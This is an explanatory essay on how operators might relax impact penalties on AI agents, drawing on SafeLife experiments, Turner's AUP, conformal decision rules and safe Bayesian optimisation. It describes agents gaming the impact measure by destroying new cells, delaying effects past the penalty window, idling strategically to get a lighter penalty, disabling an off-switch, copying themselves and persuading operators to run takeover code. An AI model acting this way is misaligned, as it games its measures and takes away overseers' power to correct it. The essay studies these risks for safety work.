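Wainwright and Eckersley used a deliberately simple penalty, which charged the agent λ for every cell that differed from its starting state, apart from its own cell and its goals. They expected this to work poorly in changing worlds. They tested the trained agents on 100 levels of each type, ten times each. These are the average results for removing red patterns, as fractions of the most the agent could have removed or damaged, starting with the heaviest penalty:

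| λ | Task done, no spawners | Green damage, no spawners | Task done, spawners | Green damage, spawners | Yellow damage, spawners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

When there were no spawners, the agent generally did more work and caused more damage as the penalty was lowered. The largest change came between λ = 1.5 and λ = 1, where the agent's share of the task rose from 0.49 to 0.70 and the average run shortened from 566 steps to 153. The agent harmed the green patterns at every setting where it did any work, so operators would have had to decide how much damage to accept.

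Results were much worse in levels with spawners. The yellow patterns there change at random, so an agent that never touches them still scores about 0.1 for yellow damage. At λ = 1.5 the agent did almost nothing and the yellow patterns were unharmed. At λ = 1 it did 29 per cent of the task, and yellow damage rose to 0.87. The first setting at which the agent did much work was therefore already one of the most destructive, and the damage then persisted until the penalty was removed entirely.

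The penalty caused this damage because every new yellow cell was a change from the starting state, so the agent could reduce its penalty by destroying the yellow cells. Wainwright and Eckersley report that, in an otherwise empty area, such an agent would destroy the spawners rather than let them create new patterns.

These results are consistent with the proof that measured impact never falls as λ is lowered, because destroying the new cells counted as reducing impact under this measure. Operators who relied on the agent's own figures could have missed the damage.

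When the task was to build patterns near spawners, even the heaviest penalty (λ = 1.5) wasn't a safe starting point. The agent did only 3 per cent of the task, but yellow damage averaged 0.27, compared with about 0.1 at the lighter settings, where the agents worked.

In a third kind of level, the agent only had to find the exit. It succeeded 64 per cent of the time with no penalty, 6.7 per cent at λ = 0.1 and 3.4 per cent at λ = 0.2, without doing any less damage to the green patterns. This may be partly because the agent had no memory and easily got stuck in loops. Operators lowering λ through these settings would have seen a mostly useless agent until they removed the penalty entirely.

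### AUP in the same game

Turner and colleagues later tried AUP in SafeLife, with a single auxiliary goal. In one of the easier building tasks, they compared final penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. At 0.1, the agent earned 98 per cent as much reward as an agent with no penalty and caused just over half the side effects. It was more cautious at 0.5, and at higher weights it stopped moving entirely.

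These weights aren't comparable with those in the other experiments. This version of AUP doesn't divide the penalty by Scale, so the threshold at λ = 1 doesn't apply. Wainwright and Eckersley's λ is the penalty for each changed cell.

A trained agent, unlike an ideal planner, may stay idle because it never found a good plan, so the agents that stopped moving don't show that useful work was impossible under that penalty. Turner and colleagues, who raised λ gradually during training, warn that if the penalty becomes too large, the agent won't have time to adapt and will stop acting to avoid it. With more training or a slower increase, an agent might have found useful work at the same final weight.

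Operators who lower λ after a long idle period could therefore get misleading results. They can calculate a lower limit on impact from an ideal planner's inaction, but that limit doesn't hold for an agent that is idle because it failed to learn.

The same weight also protected some worlds much better than others. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on the easier building task and then used a final weight of 0.1 everywhere. Compared with an unpenalized agent, AUP left these shares of the side effects:

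| Task | Side effects remaining |
|---|---|
| Building patterns, easier levels | 28% |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% |
| Building patterns, with spawners | 39% |
| Removing patterns | About 75% |

On the levels with spawners, the AUP agent earned 11 per cent more reward than the unpenalized one. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn, so a heavier penalty doesn't always make a trained agent do less of its task.

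Results also varied for the same task and weight. On the easier building task, AUP left 28 per cent of the side effects in one experiment and just over half in the other. The two experiments averaged over different sets of runs, and AUP's performance depended on which randomly generated levels the agent trained on. If operators trained only one agent at each weight, they could easily mistake a lucky set of levels for the effect of a safer weight.

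## When should operators stop, and can they undo a step too far?

Operators should stop at the first setting where the agent is useful, because they can't tell which plans the next setting would make worthwhile. Alex Turner gives this advice in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, where each step raises the impact budget *N* by one unit. Operators can find out what the agent would do with *N* + 1 units only by running it with that budget.

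Abram Demski, who gave feedback on the post, objected that the scheme tempts people to go too far. In Turner's words, it is "just asking to be abused by greedy (human) reasoning". An operator whose agent already does acceptable work may expect a slightly larger budget to produce better work, and nothing in the procedure stops them from trying it.

Turner accepted the objection but kept the scheme. An automatic rule would take the decision away from greedy operators, but Turner saw no robust way for such a rule to find the lowest setting that is both workable and safe without relying on human values. A program can raise *N* until the task score reaches a target, but to recognise that the setting is also safe, it would have to distinguish a catastrophe from a large but harmless change, which depends on what people care about. Turner also preferred an adjustable budget to a design with no settings,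 because nobody would know beforehand how much impact such a design would allow.

### The temptation to take one more step

In the three-plan example, the agent starts the modest plan at the eighth halving of λ and earns a task score of 0.6. Because scores stop at 1, any further step can add at most 0.4. Suppose a catastrophe would cost as much as 100 perfectly completed tasks are worth, and the next step has a probability *p* of causing one. Even if the step is otherwise certain to bring a perfect score, it is worth taking only if

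$$0.4\,(1-p) > 100\,p$$

which requires *p* to be below about 0.4 per cent. If most of the damage would fall on other people and the operators would bear only a tenth of it, the same calculation makes the step look worthwhile to them at any risk below 3.8 per cent.

The operators might also take the three uneventful halvings after the eighth as evidence that the next one is safe, but that one causes the catastrophe.

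*Best Reasons for Pessimism About Impact Measures*, a 2019 post on Turner's website, mentions that competitive and social pressures lead people to cut corners on safety measures, especially those that slow them down, such as the extra training time needed to start with a cautious agent and loosen the penalty slowly. A developer who skips the first fifteen penalty settings gets a product sooner than one who tries them all. If many developers have capable agents, a single developer who sets the penalty too low or drops it could cause a catastrophe, however carefully the others stopped.

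### Deciding what counts as useful

Operators need to choose the lowest acceptable task score before the first run. If they wait until they see a result, they will compare it with a perfect score, and almost any result will seem low enough to justify lowering the penalty again.

Someone has to check for harm separately from the task score. The catastrophe in the three-plan example gets a perfect score, so an operator who looked only at the score would consider the twelfth halving the best run so far.

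Under AUP, the harm that remains may be especially hard to find. If operators commit to shutting the agent down when they see bad behaviour, any action that makes shutdown more or less likely changes what the agent can expect to achieve, so AUP penalises that action. Turner expects this to make the agent much less likely to do things its operators would disapprove of. But Turner adds that if the agent does cause some small harm, it will be practically sure that nobody will find out.

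An agent can also fail by chance at a workable setting. Suppose it completes its task in 70 per cent of runs at that setting. Operators who run it once will wrongly lower λ 30 per cent of the time. If they run it three times and lower λ only after three failures, they will make that mistake 2.7 per cent of the time. The extra runs add little risk if the agent is idle or harmless, but if the setting is already dangerous, each run is another chance for damage.

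Operators are especially tempted to lower the penalty again when a result falls just below the required score. If the operators in the example had required 0.65, the modest plan would have missed by only 0.05. But the agent has no plan that scores slightly higher, so if they kept lowering the penalty, even in small steps, the next plan it adopted would be the catastrophic one.

Operators can guard against this by also choosing a minimum λ in advance and abandoning the task if the agent isn't useful by the time λ reaches it. In the example, a minimum just above 0.1 would rule out the catastrophe even if the modest plan didn't exist. Operators of a real system would have to estimate the impact of the mildest catastrophe to choose this minimum, so the minimum is only as reliable as their estimate.

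### When raising the penalty again doesn't help

If operators lower λ too far, they can raise it again, but this changes what the agent does next and doesn't undo the damage it has already done. Some errors are easy to reverse. If the agent moves files to the wrong folder, someone can move them back. Others take more work, such as a wiped server that engineers may need days to restore from backups. Publishing people's medical records is irreversible, because nobody can make readers forget them.

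Operators shouldn't count on the agent to repair the damage. AUP compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, so once a vase is broken, mending it counts as a change and may be penalized. A higher λ increases that penalty. Turner's 2018 version also carries past penalties forward, so an agent that has used most of its penalty budget on a harmful plan may stay idle until the total resets, which could take 100 years.

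Harm can also continue after the agent stops. Turner's measure is based on what would happen if the agent acted and then did nothing for a long time, so it should penalize plans that would cause damage if operators shut the agent down halfway. But operations the agent has already started don't necessarily shut down with it. For example, an automated trading program the agent set up might keep running after a heavier penalty has made the agent idle. Turner lists whether this matters as an open question.

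The worst errors take away the operators' ability to correct the agent. Turner's Theorem 3 gives a condition under which an AUP agent won't prevent its own shutdown:

$$\frac{\text{Penalty}(\text{avoiding shutdown})}{N \times \text{unit of impact}} > 1$$

Because the task score is capped, avoiding shutdown is then never worth the penalty. In one of Turner's examples, an agent believes a person is 95 per cent likely to try to switch it off. Disabling the switch would let it achieve three auxiliary goals that it would otherwise probably lose, and would incur a penalty of 0.95. With *N* = 1 and a unit of 0.5, the left side is 1.9, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

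Raising *N* to 2 brings the left side down to 0.95, and the guarantee no longer holds. Whether the agent disables the switch then depends on how much it expects to gain. Turner thinks the left side will almost always be far above 1 at cautious budgets, so the guarantee might still hold after many increases. But every increase weakens the guarantee, and operators rely on it most after they have raised the budget too far.

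The same happens in the three-plan example. Suppose operators notice what the agent is doing and try to raise λ enough to make it idle, which would bring its total down to zero. If the agent judges this by its current formula, it will resist whenever the impact of resisting is less than

$$\frac{u - \lambda I}{\lambda}$$

This limit is about 0.54 at the eighth halving, where the agent carries out the modest plan. At the twelfth, where it chooses the catastrophe, the limit is about 31, which is three times the impact of the catastrophe. The agent therefore becomes willing to do far more to avoid correction at the same step where it becomes dangerous.

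A commenter asked Turner whether an agent might copy itself so that shutting down all the copies would take longer. Turner replied that the agent would be penalized for the copies' expected impact as soon as it activated them, perhaps using up its whole budget at once. That answer also depends on the budget still being small.

### How the risk adds up

Even a small risk at each setting can add up over a long search. If each step has an independent probability *p* of causing a disaster, the probability of at least one disaster in *n* steps is

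$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each step has a 1 per cent risk, 20 steps have a total risk of about 18 per cent. The search in the earlier table took 151 steps when it started from λ = 1,000,000 with a buffer of 0.1, which would bring the total to 78 per cent. To keep the total risk of 20 steps below 1 per cent, operators would need to keep each step's risk below about 0.05 per cent.

The formula doesn't apply to every kind of risk, because steps are often not independent. If the danger is that the agent will switch to a catastrophic plan at some fixed λ, more and smaller steps lower the risk, since operators are less likely to jump over the safe band. If the impact measure has a flaw that hides some harmful plan, the same flaw affects every step. A 1 per cent chance that such a flaw exists adds at most 1 per cent to the total risk, however many steps there are.

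The formula applies to risks that come with each new run, such as training that produces a badly behaved agent or a mistake in setting up the test. Smaller steps reduce the risk of skipping the safe band, but they require more runs, which increases these other risks.

### How long to hold each setting

Harm can take time to surface, so operators who lower λ too quickly may not learn about damage from one setting until they are several steps past it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal, and the company learned of it only in August. This agent isn't known to have had an impact penalty, but operators who halved λ every week would reduce it 64-fold during a six-week delay.

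Holding each of the 21 settings in a long search for six weeks would take about two and a half years. Most of that time would be wasted, because an agent that has done nothing has no delayed effects to wait for. Operators could move quickly through the idle settings, as long as they check the agent's logs to confirm that it was idle, and wait much longer once it starts to act. They should also wait before giving a useful agent more work at the same setting.

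Waiting doesn't reveal every delayed effect. Turner's 2018 agent plans within a long period called an epoch. In a trick Turner calls impact shunting, the agent delays an effect until after the epoch ends so that the penalty doesn't cover it. If an epoch lasts 100 years, operators couldn't practically wait long enough to see the effect.

The penalty also captures less of an action's long-term impact as the end of the epoch approaches, so an agent might stay idle for most of the epoch and act near the end. Turner considers a commitment to shut down any agent that does nothing for a long time and then starts acting again, but asks how far anyone can trust this. Under gradual relaxation, an idle agent is supposed to start work after operators lower λ, so the commitment would have to apply only to agents that start acting while λ stays the same.

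### Whether the agent would try to change its own setting

An agent that understood the procedure might try to manipulate it. For instance, it might behave well on a small budget to get a larger one, then use the larger budget to cause harm.

Turner argues that an agent with a small impact budget wouldn't help its later self get a larger one, because the agent judges plans differently when its budget is small. Such help would lead to much more impact than doing nothing, and the small-budget agent would incur a penalty for that impact as if it had caused it directly. Turner concludes that the two wouldn't cooperate, even tacitly, with each doing its part because it predicts that the other will. The agent would do its task as well as its small budget allowed.

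The three-plan example supports this as long as the agent counts its later actions as its own impact. At the eighth halving, the modest plan totals 0.21. If operators lowered λ to 0.024, the agent would later cause the catastrophe, which totals −2.91 under its current formula, so it has no reason to seek a lighter penalty. It also has no reason to seek a heavier one, because that would make it idle and reduce its total to zero.

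However, Turner measures the agent's impact against a baseline in which it does nothing, and operators who relax the penalty gradually will lower λ if the agent does nothing. If the agent can predict this, its later self's actions may count as part of the baseline and incur no penalty. At the eighth halving, the agent could then earn 0.21 by working, or stay idle until operators lowered λ far enough for its later self to earn a perfect score. It would prefer to wait, and the operators would conclude that the penalty was still too heavy.

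Turner's decision rule may prevent an agent from waiting for a lower λ, because the agent plans all its future actions using its current formula. An agent that followed the rule literally wouldn't expect its budget to change, but a capable agent that accurately predicted its operators' behaviour might. Setting a minimum λ in advance would limit what the agent could gain by waiting. With the minimum just above 0.1, waiting would lead only to the modest plan.

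A commenter on Turner's work suggested that an agent could also manipulate its operators by gaining their trust for a single purpose: getting them to run a particular piece of code. The code would create a second agent that took over the world and gave the first agent a high task score, while leaving the first agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals about the same. An agent might use the same kind of narrow persuasion to get operators to lower λ.

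Turner doubted that this would escape the penalty, because an agent whose ally ruled the world would be much more secure, which would help it with nearly every goal. The commenter replied that the second agent could hinder the auxiliary goals just enough to cancel the gain. Turner also relied on a safeguard called intent verification, which penalizes any action that doesn't help the agent with its assigned task more than doing nothing would. The commenter thought intent verification might be enough for safety by itself, in which case it would be hard to credit AUP with the result. Intent verification also wouldn't stop an agent from strategically staying idle, since it applies only to actions.

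### Why a setting that works may not last

Operators who stop at a good λ may find that the same value later gives less protection. In a version of AUP with a single auxiliary goal, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\frac{|Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)|}{Q(s,\varnothing)}$$

The penalty is divided by the agent's ability to achieve the goal if it waits. As the agent becomes more powerful, this number grows, so the same gain in ability leads to a smaller penalty.

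Suppose an agent's ability runs from 0 to 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 has a penalty of 0.8λ, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 has a penalty of only 0.1λ. Turner considers the second increase far more worrying. An agent might achieve the first by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but the second would probably involve taking power away from people. If λ is 2 and the agent can gain at most 1 point of task reward, the penalty would rule out the first increase and might allow the second.

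In 2020, Turner proposed rescaling the penalty. The new version measures the agent's ability to achieve its own assigned task, counts only increases, and divides them by what the agent loses by waiting:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\left(V_a - V_\varnothing,\; 0\right)}{V(s) - Q(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $V_a$ is how well the agent could do its task from the state it reaches by acting, and $V_\varnothing$ is the same for the state it reaches by waiting. $V(s)$ is the best it can expect from its current state. If no action gives an immediate reward and later rewards count almost as much as earlier ones, the move that increases the agent's ability most has a penalty of about λ, however small the increase. Raising its ability from 0.9 to 0.99 then carries about the same penalty as raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, if each is the largest increase available.

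This keeps the penalty from shrinking as the agent gains power, but λ still doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of power. An action that achieves half the largest available increase has a penalty of about λ/2, whether the largest increase is 0.1 or 0.8. A more capable agent with larger increases available could therefore gain more power for the same penalty.

Turner tested the new formula in Correction, the small world where the agent can disable its off-switch. The earlier learning agent disabled the switch at any λ up to 1, while the agent using the new formula did so only at λ = 0.125 or below. Turner left open whether the formula would lead to moderate behaviour in more complex worlds. A commenter objected that it sets the task and the penalty against each other, so the agent would probably either do nothing or simply maximise its reward, depending on λ. If so, operators lowering λ would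 never find a useful setting.

Turner's 2018 version recalculates the paperclip unit as the agent gains resources, which should keep the penalty on roughly the same scale. Even so, Turner points out that an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware might make several times as many paperclips with the same budget, because it would use the budget more efficiently. An agent with a harmful plan might also do more harm.

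If the agent instead keeps the smallest unit it has ever calculated, its budget can only shrink. It may gradually become idle at a value of *N* that used to work, which would tempt operators to raise *N* again. They would have no record of what the agent does at the new setting, and it may have become more capable since they last tested it.

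## Can the penalty be adjusted automatically from observed harm?

A program can adjust the penalty weight λ after every action, raising it when the agent causes harm and lowering it when it doesn't. This keeps the average rate of harm near a target that operators choose. This method suits small, frequent harms, such as a dropped parcel, better than catastrophes, because the program raises λ only after the agent has caused harm.

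Turner doubted that an automatic rule could find a safe setting without relying on human values. This method relies on them, because someone has to judge after each action whether it did harm.

### The update rule

The rule comes from conformal decision theory, a way of tuning how cautious a system is from the results of its past decisions. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give each action a loss ℓ, from 0 for no harm to 1 for a full violation. Operators choose a target τ for the average loss and a step size η. After each action, the program sets

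$$\lambda_{\text{next}} = \lambda + \eta(\ell - \tau)$$

With η = 0.1 and a 5 per cent target, a safe action lowers λ by 0.005 and a full violation raises it by 0.095. Nineteen safe actions cancel one violation, so λ stays level in the long run only if one action in 20 is a violation.

Adding up *n* updates and rearranging gives

$$\text{average loss} = \tau + \frac{\lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}}}{\eta n}$$

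This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds however the agent or the world behaves. The average loss can exceed the target only if λ has risen. If λ can't rise above some ceiling, the excess shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

λ has an upper limit if a high enough value stops the harm. Lekeufack and colleagues call this condition "eventually safe" and warn against assuming it holds outside particular fields. For example, if the agent has a harmful plan with no measured impact, λ may rise without limit while the harm continues.

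In one simulation, a robot crosses a busy square where the pedestrians follow the recorded movements of real people. The program adjusts λ, the weight on a penalty for coming close to people, to keep the robot's average distance from the nearest person at 2 metres or more. With no penalty, the robot crossed in 8.6 seconds but hit someone. With a heavy fixed penalty, it never reached the other side. With the adjustable penalty, it crossed safely in 16 to 17 seconds at the three larger step sizes.

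At the smallest step size, λ changed too slowly and the robot hit someone, which the penalty was meant to prevent. This happened even though the robot's average distance from the nearest person in that run was 3.3 metres, well above the target.

### A weight at which the agent always takes the default

Overman and Bayati apply the rule to their AUP-style penalty, in which a group of overseers compares each action with a safe default. They prove that in this case λ has an upper bound.

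In any one situation, the agent takes the default action once λ reaches the highest return on impact among the other actions. The threshold $\bar\lambda$ is the largest of these values across all situations. When λ is at or above $\bar\lambda$, the agent always takes the default action and λ stops rising.

The proof assumes that the default action never causes harm, but a car that does nothing as it enters a curve can crash. It also assumes that every other action has a penalty above zero, since no λ can deter an action with no measured impact. Finally, Overman and Bayati assume a finite number of situations and actions, which ensures the threshold is finite.

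A lower λ may be enough to prevent harm, because only the harmful actions have to score below the default. If a harmful action raises the task score by at most *B* and has a penalty of at least κ, any λ of *B*/κ or more rules it out. If *B* = 1 and κ = 0.5, a λ of 2 is enough. But if the overseers' scores may be wrong by 0.2 in total, the penalty could be too low by 0.4, because it compares two sets of scores. κ could then be as low as 0.1, and operators would need a λ of 10.

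### Where λ starts

Overman and Bayati use the ceiling to limit the average loss over the first *n* actions:

$$\text{average loss} \le \tau + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight, and the numerator is the largest number of violations the agent can commit beyond the target. With a threshold of 0.8 and η = 0.1, this number is nine if λ starts at zero and one if it starts at the threshold. Over 100 actions with a 5 per cent target, starting at the threshold instead of zero lowers the limit on the average loss from 14 per cent to 6 per cent. If λ starts one step higher, at 0.9, the maximum excess is zero.

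Overman and Bayati use an agent with only two actions to show that the excess can happen. One action is a harmless default. The other always does harm, scores 0.8 more than the default and has an impact of 1. If λ starts at zero, the agent does harm nine times in a row before λ passes 0.8. If λ starts at 0.8, the agent takes the default first and does harm on its second action. From then on it does harm once in every 20 actions, which is exactly the rate the target allows.

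A heavy starting penalty therefore prevents the initial run of violations, which supports the way gradual relaxation begins. It doesn't prevent the later ones.

These limits assume that someone reports each loss correctly and immediately. If a report can arrive up to *D* actions late, the bound allows *D* more violations. An agent that takes ten actions a day and whose harms take up to six weeks to surface could commit 420 more violations.

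Consistent mistakes in the reports don't cancel out the way random ones tend to. If reviewers miss half of all violations, the program holds the reported rate at 5 per cent while the true rate is 10 per cent. Turner expects any harm that remains under AUP to be well hidden. The program would count hidden harm as safe behaviour and keep lowering λ.

### Text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players face moral choices. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action would be. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers, each looking at one concern, such as honesty or physical harm. The default was the action with the fewest ethical violations.

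They ran the game *Hero of Kendrickstone* ten times at each setting, for 100 steps each time, with λ starting at 0 and η = 0.1. These are the averages:

| Setting | Violation rate | Highest λ reached | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | – | 35.0 |
| 5% target | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| 10% target | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| 15% target | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

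λ rose higher under stricter targets, and the agent earned less reward. At the 15 per cent target, the agent earned about as much as it did with no penalty and committed about 40 per cent fewer violations. Overman and Bayati suggest that the rate missed the 5 per cent target because 100 steps were too few for the initial excess to fade. Since λ started at zero in every game, the results don't test the safer start their theorem recommends.

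The agent lost more reward in a second game, *Pendragon Rising*. With the 10 per cent target, violations fell from 30 per cent to 8.2 per cent, but the agent kept only 76 per cent of the reward. In a separate coding experiment, the rate of harm also stayed close to most of the targets.

The default has a loss of 0 per cent in the table by definition, because it is the least bad option available and the loss counts only the violations that an action adds to that option's. The default could still involve violations itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations both to choose the default and to calculate the loss, so the program would not have corrected for any kind of violation that the model overlooked.

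### A changing gridworld

Overman and Bayati also compared the method with AUP at a fixed λ. Their agent crosses a 120-cell grid to reach a goal while eight species of wildlife appear and die off. Wildlife is plentiful in summer and sparse in winter, and a full cycle lasts 50 steps. Any step that ends in an occupied cell counts as a violation.

The fixed agent used λ = 0.2, and the adaptive agent had a target violation rate of 22.5 per cent. Over five runs of 1,000 steps, their violation rates were nearly equal, at 22.5 and 22.9 per cent. The adaptive agent earned more reward, 70 compared with 62, and its violation rate varied far less from run to run.

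To compare behaviour by season, Overman and Bayati also started both agents from the same summer and winter scenes and ran them for 70 steps. Harm in this table is the amount of wildlife in the cells where the agent's steps ended:

| Season | Agent | Harm | Longest wait (steps) | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Fixed λ | 88 | 24 | 34 |
| Summer | Adaptive λ | 61 | 14 | 24 |
| Winter | Fixed λ | 19 | 33 | 19 |
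| Winter | Adaptive λ | 55 | 12 | 36 |

The adaptive agent did less harm in summer but nearly three times as much in winter, and slightly more overall (116 against 107). Overman and Bayati consider this the right tradeoff because winter cells hold less wildlife and the extra exploration earns more reward. But the program's loss records only whether a step did harm, not how much, so entering a crowded cell counts the same as entering a nearly empty one.

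This world was designed to show the weakness of a fixed λ, so we can infer little from the comparison about worlds that don't change. Waiting, the default action, can also do harm here, because an agent that stays in a cell where wildlife has appeared commits a violation. The theorem's assumption of a strictly harmless default therefore fails.

### Why the rule doesn't prevent an irreversible mistake

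The rule lowers λ after every safe action, even when the agent is already useful. Gradual relaxation stops at the first useful setting, but this rule keeps lowering λ until harm is observed.

Suppose the agent in the three-plan example chooses again at every step. With η = 0.1, a 5 per cent target and λ starting at 0.7, it does nothing for 21 steps and then carries out the modest plan 111 times. By step 133, λ has fallen to 0.04, below the switching point, and the agent causes the catastrophe. The program then raises λ to 0.135, and the agent returns to the modest plan. If the world could be reset, the agent would cause the catastrophe again every 20 steps, a rate of 5 per cent, which meets the program's target.

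A lower target only postpones this. With a target of one in a million, each safe step lowers λ by one ten-millionth, so λ takes a million steps to fall from 0.7 to 0.6. With a target of zero, λ never falls, and an agent that starts idle stays idle.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate and is less well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. They recommend using it alongside a monitor that checks individual actions.

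Operators could also set a minimum λ, as in gradual relaxation. The bound on average loss still holds as long as the minimum is below the threshold $\bar\lambda$, since a minimum can only raise λ. Operators need a minimum of zero in any case, because a negative λ would reward the agent for impact. But setting a minimum high enough to rule out catastrophes still requires an estimate of their impact.

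### Certifying settings one at a time

Fixed-sequence testing also begins at the cautious end, but it stops at the first setting that operators can't show to be safe. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, use it to tune prediction systems, such as one that labels the objects in a photograph. Applied to an impact penalty, it would work like this:

1. Choose the highest acceptable rate of harm, τ, and the acceptable chance of being wrong, δ.
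2. List the values of λ from the most cautious to the least, before seeing any test results.
3. Test the first value, and calculate the probability of seeing so little harm if its true rate were just above τ.
4. If that probability is at most δ, certify the value and test the next one.
5. Stop at the first value that fails.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified value has a true rate of harm of at most τ. Operators test the values in order and stop at the first failure, so they can certify an unsafe value only if they certify the first unsafe value on the list. The probability of that error is at most δ, however many values are on the list.

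The guarantee covers all the certified values at once, so operators can choose any of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually choose the least cautious one. Operators relaxing an impact penalty could instead choose the most cautious value at which the agent is useful.

The guarantee holds even if the agent suddenly switches plans, because each setting has to pass its own test and operators infer nothing about it from neighbouring settings. The guarantee also doesn't require the rate of harm to rise steadily as λ falls.

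The main requirement is that operators draw the test tasks independently and from the same mix of tasks that the agent will face. *Learn then Test* tries every setting on existing data, so a bad setting only produces wrong answers on old examples. An agent's actions change what happens next, so operators would have to run the agent at each setting. If they did this in the real world, they would detect an unsafe setting only after it caused harm. They would therefore need a simulator, and the guarantee would carry over only if the agent behaved the same way outside it.

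Rare harms also require a great many tests. If operators see no harm at all in *n* tests, they can certify a setting once $(1-\tau)^n$ is at most δ. With δ at 10 per cent, they need this many tests at each setting:

| Highest acceptable rate of harm | Harmless tests needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 |
| One in a million | About 2.3 million |

*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) shows this difficulty in practice. It uses fixed-sequence testing to decide when a language model should answer and when it should hold back. Across 300 trials, no order of testing certified any policy at a limit of 0.5 per cent. The study also found a correlation of 0.45 between errors on repeated answers to the same problem. Similarly, running an agent 45 times on one task may provide much less evidence than running it once on each of 45 tasks.

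Other recent work extends the method to AI agents, with guarantees that depend on the mix of tasks. *When to Forget* (2026) uses it to decide when an agent on a long job can drop old material from its context. If no setting passes, the agent keeps everything. The guarantee holds only if future tasks come from the same source as the test tasks. *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026), which tests how much stored information a language model can discard, gives a guarantee for an equal mix of task types, but not for any single type or for a deployment with different proportions. An agent could therefore pass overall and still be unsafe on an uncommon type of task.

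### Expanding outwards from a safe setting

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, a method for finding good settings without trying unsafe ones. It is meant for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice could cause pain. SafeOpt starts from at least one setting known to be safe and uses the results there to work out which nearby settings must also be safe.

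Each setting has a safety score that must stay at or above a limit *h*. SafeOpt assumes that the score can't change by more than *L* for each unit of distance between settings, a property called Lipschitz continuity. If the score at λ is at least *s*, then another setting λ′ is safe whenever

$$s - L\,|\lambda - \lambda'| \ge h$$

For example, if *h* is 0.5, *L* is 2 and the score at λ = 1 is at least 0.9, every setting down to λ = 0.8 is safe. Testing at 0.8 may then show that lower settings are safe too. At each step, SafeOpt tests the setting with the most uncertain score among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe range.

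Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt tests only safe settings and eventually finds one close to the best it can safely reach. Their version uses a single score for both performance and safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) measures the two separately. An impact penalty would need separate measures because the catastrophic plan in the three-plan example gets a perfect task score.

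A heavy impact penalty is a natural starting point for SafeOpt, but a sudden switch of plan violates the smoothness assumption. Suppose the safety score in the three-plan example is 1 when the agent does nothing or carries out the modest plan, and 0 when it causes the catastrophe. The score stays at 1 until λ falls to 0.044, then drops to 0. With *h* = 0.5 and *L* = 2, SafeOpt would take a score of 1 at λ = 0.2 as evidence that every setting down to zero is safe, including those that produce the catastrophe.

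A larger *L* doesn't solve the problem. If operators consider only settings 0.01 apart, *L* has to be 100 to allow for the score dropping from 1 to 0 between neighbouring settings. A perfect score then proves safety only within a distance of 0.005, which is less than one step, so SafeOpt never leaves its starting point.

Operators could avoid the jump with a safety score that changes smoothly, such as the modest plan's total minus the catastrophe's. In the example, this score falls by 9 for each unit that λ falls. But to calculate it, operators would have to know about the catastrophe and its impact, and they could then work out the switching point directly. The jump might also be less of a problem for an agent with many different tasks, each with its own switching point. Its average rate of harm could rise gradually as λ falls, though the first catastrophe would still come without warning.

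SafeOpt can fail even when the safety score is smooth. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), most implementations replace the proven margins of error with a rule of thumb, which loses the guarantee. The proven margins depend on a measure of how complicated the unknown function is, and engineers have no reliable way to put a limit on that measure. Both problems led to unsafe tests in the paper's simulations. The paper's alternative method relies only on a known *L* and a limit on measurement noise. It is easier to justify for a machine with well-understood physics, but it would also fail if there were a sudden switch.

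More recent work keeps the same basic assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows many more kinds of measurement noise but still assumes a smooth function. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists a safe starting set as a key assumption and mentions safety violations caused by badly chosen model settings.

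Sui and colleagues also assume that a test doesn't change the conditions for later tests. An agent that makes lasting changes breaks this assumption even if it does no harm, because a setting that was safe before those changes may not be safe after them.

### Using a safe agent's record

A newer method uses the record of a safe policy to judge an untested one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a policy known to be safe and a new policy that performs better but may be dangerous. For each action in the safe policy's record, they calculate how many times more likely the new policy is to take it, and weight any resulting harm by that ratio. They then limit the ratio, which determines how far the new policy can depart from the safe one.

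The method keeps the expected loss below a limit the user chooses, even if harm doesn't rise steadily as the limit on the ratio is relaxed. It assumes that the world responds to actions as it did when the safe policy was running. Prinster and colleagues tested it on tasks including medical question answering and the design of biological molecules. In molecule design, moderate caution sometimes improved results because the system wasted fewer attempts on designs that couldn't work.

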